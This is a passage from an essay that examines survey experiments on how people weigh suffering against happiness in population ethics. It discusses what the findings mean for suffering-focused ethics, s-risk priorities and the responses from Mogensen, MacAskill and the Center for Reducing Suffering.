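In Study 3d, half of the 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one of 2,000 people, 1,000 at −100 and the other 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. Everyone in both civilisations had a life not worth living, and participants had to accept this before they could continue. If they mainly wanted as little suffering as possible, the comparison should have been easy for them.

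With the second thousand at −90, the larger civilisation has a total of −190,000 and the smaller one −100,000. Neither contains any happiness, so counting each unit of suffering *k* times as much as a unit of happiness just multiplies both totals by *k*, and the smaller civilisation has the better total for every *k* above zero. Classical utilitarians, strict negative utilitarians and everybody in between must therefore agree that the smaller civilisation is better. The larger civilisation is better only by average, at −95 against −100.

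Participants tended to choose the larger population. On a scale from 1 (the averagist answer) to 7 (the totalist answer), the mean was 2.3 to 2.5 when the extra people were at −10 and 3.3 to 3.65 when they were at −90. The preference for adding people in near-maximal agony was therefore mild, but someone who wanted to minimise suffering would have chosen the opposite. In Study 3a, too, the median participant thought the ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100 people, not zero. Participants seem to have preferred less total suffering when the averages were equal, but often to have put the average first when the two conflicted. If so, the extra happiness that people asked for in Studies 1a to 1c is a demand about the make-up of a population and need not come from a wish to reduce total suffering.

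Some participants may not have realised that the second civilisation was the first with more miserable people added, because they saw the two side by side and the wording did not say so. When asked directly, participants said it would be bad for new unhappy people to come into existence even if their lives would be less bad than the current average (3.31, where 4 is neutral). In the unhappy condition, 35% gave this totalist answer to the general question after giving averagist answers to the concrete ones. Participants rejected the averagist conclusion in the abstract and accepted it when they compared particular civilisations, whereas the anonymous evaluator is troubled that people might accept it "when thinking abstractly".

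The researchers also told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. Those who reflected gave less averagist answers overall (p = .005). But among participants who judged unhappy populations, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .51), and their average answer after reflection still favoured adding people at −90.

### Unfamiliar arithmetic

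All these tasks require people to treat welfare as a quantity, and many participants could not or would not do so. In Study 3b, 825 people chose between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, or between 4,000 at −60 and 6,000 at −40. Both populations in each pair had the same total, 240,000 units of happiness or unhappiness. Participants preferred the population with the better average just as strongly when the populations were unhappy as when they were happy, though the researchers had predicted a stronger preference for unhappy ones.

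Fewer than half of participants (47%) recognised that the totals were equal. When the researchers asked for the total in the smaller civilisation, 35% of those who read about happiness and 26% of those who read about unhappiness calculated it correctly. A common mistake was to give one person's level, 60, as the total for everybody.

The anonymous evaluator cites these errors and asks whether the answers are just random behaviour by people the researchers forced into a utilitarian framework. The abstract of the evaluation, which The Unjournal published, describes the participants as resisting "purely arithmetic approaches to population welfare". The evaluator adds that real people don't stay at a fixed level, so someone at +100 will probably adapt downwards and someone at −50 upwards.

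The answers in Study 3b were not random. Random answers would average about 4, but the means were around 2.3 at all three population sizes, and the pattern was the same among participants who got every calculation right. However, a participant who sees 60 beside 40 can choose the better number without thinking about totals, so the preference for averages may partly reflect which figures the researchers showed. Goodwin and his co-authors suggest that people might focus more on totals when these are easier to work out.

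Some participants also misunderstood the happiness scale. In Study 3c, 159 of the 622 people recruited failed to say that someone at level 0 feels neither good nor bad, and 96 of those 159 thought that such a person was extremely unhappy. The researchers used much the same scale in Studies 2a and 2b, but checked only whether participants accepted its two ends. If participants in those studies also misunderstood the zero point, this could have affected the neutral ratings in particular, and with them the calculation that makes the unhappy person count for more.

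Other participants understood the scale but rejected the researchers' assumption that zero separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. In Study 3d, 67 people rejected the claim that lives below zero are not worth living, while only 16 rejected the claim that lives above zero are worth living. In their discussion of limitations, Caviola and colleagues suggest a possible reason, using Van Gogh as an example. He may have suffered more than he enjoyed, but many people would still think his life worth living because of what he achieved. The researchers left these 83 refusals out of the main analysis. The anonymous evaluator warned about this kind of selection, but the results followed the same pattern when the researchers included everyone.

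## What the result means for suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Three years earlier, Goodwin's co-author Althaus had proposed a survey of how people trade suffering against happiness (*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, 2018). The results were meant to help people who want to improve the long-term future decide whether to work on lowering the risk of human extinction or on lowering s-risks. Some projects, such as promoting international cooperation, probably do both, but Althaus thought it implausible that any single project would be the most cost-effective way of doing both.

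### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

A person's N-ratio is how many times more important they think it is to reduce bads than to increase goods. Their E-ratio is the ratio of good to bad they expect the future to contain. The case for reducing s-risks, or for otherwise improving the future without making it more likely to happen, gets stronger the further the N-ratio is above the E-ratio, while the case for preventing extinction gets stronger the further it is below.

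If the bad in the expected future totals 1, the good totals E and the future is worth E − N. The table, which is not in Althaus's proposal, gives this value for equal weights, for both ends of the range from Studies 1a to 1c, and for the 100 to 1 ratio from the button pilot.

| E-ratio | N-ratio 1 | N-ratio 1.5 | N-ratio 3 | N-ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 998.5 | 997 | 900 |
| 50 | 49 | 48.5 | 47 | −50 |
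| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −98 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −99.5 |

For someone who expects 1,000 times as much good as bad, moving from equal weights to an N-ratio of 3 reduces the value they assign to the future by 0.2%. The same move changes their assessment of the future from good to bad only if their E-ratio is between 1 and 3, meaning they expect a nearly balanced future. Moving to an N-ratio of 100 changes the assessment for everyone with an E-ratio between 1 and 100.

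The N-ratio can also affect priorities when the future is clearly good. If extinction would leave nothing good or bad, and humanity will almost certainly survive, then lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the expected bads by (E/N − 1) percent. With an E-ratio of 10, that is 9% for a classical utilitarian and 2.3% for someone with an N-ratio of 3. Only E divided by N matters, so tripling the N-ratio has the same effect as cutting the E-ratio to a third. Probably no one can estimate the E-ratio to within a factor of three.

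Both ratios also have to use the same units. If a person's E-ratio already allows for torture being more intense than falling in love, applying the 3 to 1 ratio from Study 1a would count that difference in intensity twice. They should use something closer to the 1.5 to 1 from Study 1c.

Althaus's sample question asked people to imagine creating a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and X people in a utopia, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. This closely resembles the button pilot's question, so it would probably have produced similarly high ratios. Althaus expected wording to matter. The plan was to ask a few hundred effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) thirty such questions. If those who gave high numbers on some questions did not also give high numbers on the rest, there would be no general N-ratio to measure. The published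 experiments can't show whether there is one, because each participant in Studies 1a to 1c answered only one trade-off question.

Althaus conceded that most respondents might be making up their numbers, but thought this was often better than making up the whole decision. The later pilots weaken that defence because one wording of the question produced a ratio of 8.5 to 1 and another produced 100 to 1. Someone with an E-ratio of 50 would judge the future good using the first ratio and bad using the second.

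### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Even with an N-ratio of 100, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Some defenders of suffering-focused ethics deny this, at least for extreme suffering, but others accept it. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out in *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* that one can give suffering special priority and still think that pleasure can outweigh it.

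Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines an argument for the stronger view. According to its conclusion, some lives contain so much suffering that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. The argument has four steps:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. A single tortured life must then also be worse than any number of these mildly bad lives. Suppose it were no worse than *k* of them. Two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* mildly bad ones, three no worse than 3*k*, and so on until the result contradicts step 1.
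3. Whatever good lives one adds to a world, adding enough mildly bad lives with them makes the world worse overall.
4. Now replace those mildly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 2 this is worse still, so the good lives don't make up for it.

Mogensen also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that it doesn't depend on people who are the same in both (separability).

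Most participants in the experiments rejected the view that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Anyone who held that view should have required 100% of people to be happy in the version of Study 1b with two extremes, but the mean answer was 72%. With a standard deviation of about 20 points, at most about a third of participants can have answered 100%. The same calculation gives the same limit for Study 1a.

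But other answers fit Mogensen's premises quite well. In Study 3c, participants were on average close to indifferent between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion people at −50, although the second population contains 500,000 times as much suffering. That suggests some sympathy with step 1, though −50 is not mild suffering. In Study 1b, participants wanted 62% of people in bliss when the rest felt only slightly worse than neutral, so enough mildly unhappy people could spoil a blissful world, as in step 3.

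People who care about averages or proportions can avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 4. One tortured person among a million happy ones hardly changes the average, whereas enough mildly unhappy people would bring it below zero. An averagist would therefore see replacing them with the tortured person as an improvement. This view gives up separability, so the value of adding people would depend on others whom nobody can affect. Mogensen thinks this has serious drawbacks. Parfit argued, for example, that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. No participant answered all of these questions, so we can only guess that the answers fit together in this way.

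Mogensen doesn't claim that anyone should accept the conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it appears to make human extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Raising the limit to ten billion such lives hardly helps, because one estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, which is a billion billion times as many. Mogensen sees more promise in denying step 1 or step 3. Denying step 3 means holding that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad ones can outweigh them.

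The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, replies that one can accept Mogensen's conclusion and still oppose extinction, because killing everybody might be comparably bad in itself and a surviving humanity might reduce wild animal suffering. The Center recognises that the first reason depends on how extinction happens, since people could also voluntarily stop having children.

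### Public opinion and worst cases

In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering notes that the asymmetry in Study 3a seemed to grow with population size. It infers that people on average care more about preventing a very large unhappy population than about creating a very large happy one, and concludes that institutions representing these people would prioritize preventing the worst outcomes. The Center doesn't argue that popularity makes this priority right.

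The largest civilisation in Study 3a had 10 billion people at any one time. The Center acknowledges that nobody has tested much larger numbers, but thinks the asymmetry would probably persist, and might well grow, with trillions or quadrillions of people. The ratings give little support for further growth. Participants' general dislike of very large populations may explain the growth up to 10 billion, and even the raw ratings of unhappy civilisations were levelling off. The first thousandfold increase in size lowered them by 0.48 points and the second by 0.24. It would also be odd to base policy directly on these preferences, because the median participant thought the ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, and hardly anyone would want a government to aim for that.

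Another gap in the argument is that nobody in Study 3a chose between preventing a miserable civilisation and creating a happy one. The outcomes were also certain, whereas a government would have to consider how likely each outcome is and how much policy could affect it.

The Center points out that philosophers have explored views on which each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. On such a view, the N-ratio depends on the size of the population. If, for example, the value of happy lives grew with the square root of their number, 10,000 happy people would make up for 100 unhappy ones, but a trillion would make up for only a million. The required ratio would rise from 100:1 to 1,000,000:1. If people think this way, a ratio measured for a world of 1,000 people greatly understates their concern about s-risks. Study 3a is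 compatible with this possibility but is far from establishing it.

The Center also cites two surveys. In one, about 45% of 99 respondents would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. In the other, about a third of 14,866 respondents ranked "minimizing suffering" first among aims for a future civilisation. The button pilot seems more relevant because settling other planets would create new populations, and the Center suggests that people might demand a similarly high ratio there. But this large conclusion would rest on 172 people's answers to one question.

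### MacAskill's use of the paper

The philosopher William MacAskill cites the same experiments in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues for giving future generations much more weight. In a chapter against the intuition of neutrality, MacAskill reports that participants were as positive about a new happy person as they were negative about a new unhappy one. Vinding accepts this as an accurate summary of one question, but objects that MacAskill leaves out the trade ratios, the asymmetry in Study 3a and the button pilot. Vinding's critique also appears in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on suffering focused ethics* (2023).

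MacAskill replied that weighing happiness against suffering is a separate issue, because it arises even when the population is fixed, and pointed to the next chapter of the book. There MacAskill argues that the worst possible world is much more bad than the best is good, and that a future needs considerably more good than bad to be worth having.

Studies 2a and 2b were the right ones to cite against the intuition of neutrality. But a reader of only that chapter would not learn that the paper's first three experiments found an asymmetry. MacAskill's view in the following chapter is close to what participants said in those experiments. He and Vinding still disagree, mostly about whether anything can outweigh extreme suffering. MacAskill objects that if nothing can, a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of preventing one life of suffering seems to matter more than a guaranteed trillion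 lives of bliss. Vinding answers that this objection mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities.

### A negative total for the world

When Contestabile doubles the weight of low scores on the 0-to-10 ladder, the world's total becomes negative, but this result depends at least as much on treating 5 as neutral as on the doubling.

With a mean score of 5.3 and a neutral point of 5, the steps above neutral exceed the steps below it by 0.3 per person. Counting the steps below double makes the total negative if they average more than 0.3 per person, as they would if a fifth of the world's people were at 3. If the neutral point were 4, the surplus would be 1.3 per person. Even with the steps below counted double, it would take something like a third of the world's people at 0, the worst possible life, to cancel that surplus.

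Contestabile defends 5 as the neutral point by citing evidence that people who choose 5 are often dissatisfied, and a pilot study in which 128 people placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 on average. If the neutral point is 5.3, the surplus disappears before suffering gets any extra weight. However, Caviola and colleagues asked when it would be better for a world to exist than not, and a person can be dissatisfied with life and still glad to be alive.

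MacAskill has similarly objected that a score below the midpoint doesn't necessarily mean that suffering dominates a person's life. Contestabile answers that anyone who excludes mildly low scores must also exclude mildly high ones, and that the total is still negative when both are excluded. This reply works against a critic who wants to ignore scores close to 5, but not against one who thinks the neutral point is lower than 5.

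### Evolution and bias

Even if most people give suffering extra weight, evolution might have led them to do so whether or not it is right. Caviola and colleagues suggest an explanation based on error management theory, the idea that natural selection favours a tendency to make the less harmful kind of mistake. Failing to avoid a danger can kill an animal, while missing an opportunity rarely does. This could explain why the worst suffering feels more intense than the best happiness, and perhaps also why some people give suffering extra weight when the two are equally intense.

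Carl Shulman, whom the authors thank for comments on their research, made a related argument in a 2012 essay. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes the main passage in *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. Shulman writes that an orgasm may be less pleasant than a deadly injury is painful because death reduces reproductive success far more than a single sex act increases it. But he writes that much more intense pleasures could exist, and by default he expects that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain.

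If Shulman's argument about intensity is right, future beings could be much happier than anyone is now, which is a reason to raise the E-ratio. The argument lowers the N-ratio only for people who give suffering extra weight because they picture it as more intense. It doesn't account for the 1.5 to 1 ratio in Study 1c, where the intensities were equal. To explain that ratio as a bias, we have to assume that a habit of caution carries over into an imaginary case where nothing is uncertain. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

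The Center replies mainly that the objection assumes happiness can make up for suffering, which is the point in dispute. It adds that some people who have known intense pleasure and only milder pain still consider suffering more important, and that most of us are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest bliss. Evolution may also have given us what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an "existence bias", a tendency to favour continued existence almost no matter what.

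Some of the experimental results look like a bias in favour of people existing, including the slight preference for adding a neutral person and the preference for an unhappy civilisation to have 100 people rather than none. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake. If an evolutionary origin discredits an intuition, it discredits some on each side, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

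### The authors' own reading

Caviola and colleagues call their investigation "purely descriptive" and advise caution about drawing moral conclusions directly from what people find intuitive. They cite the preference for adding people at −90 as one judgment that seems unreasonable. They think the research is useful partly because it could help philosophers recognise which of their own intuitions come from unreliable ways of thinking.

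Goodwin and his co-authors see one pattern that might matter in practice. Participants gave more totalist answers when asked to reflect, which suggests that many people might support a broadly totalist view, on which future generations deserve far more weight than they now get. The researchers add that it is too early to draw practical conclusions, and the evidence is indeed thin. In Study 3c, participants who had been told to think long and hard still tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50, although the larger population has 500,000 times as much total happiness. Totalism also raises the stakes of both extinction and s-risks, so accepting it doesn't settle which of them to work on.

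Althaus has become more sceptical of such surveys since the 2018 proposal. Althaus warned against drawing strong conclusions from one study, and also wrote a comic scene in which Toby Ord, Shulman and the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik hear the results of Study 1b and agree to do less of this kind of research.

Reporting that people give suffering extra weight does not commit Goodwin to suffering-focused ethics. He and his co-authors take no position in the paper on whether people are right to weigh it that way.
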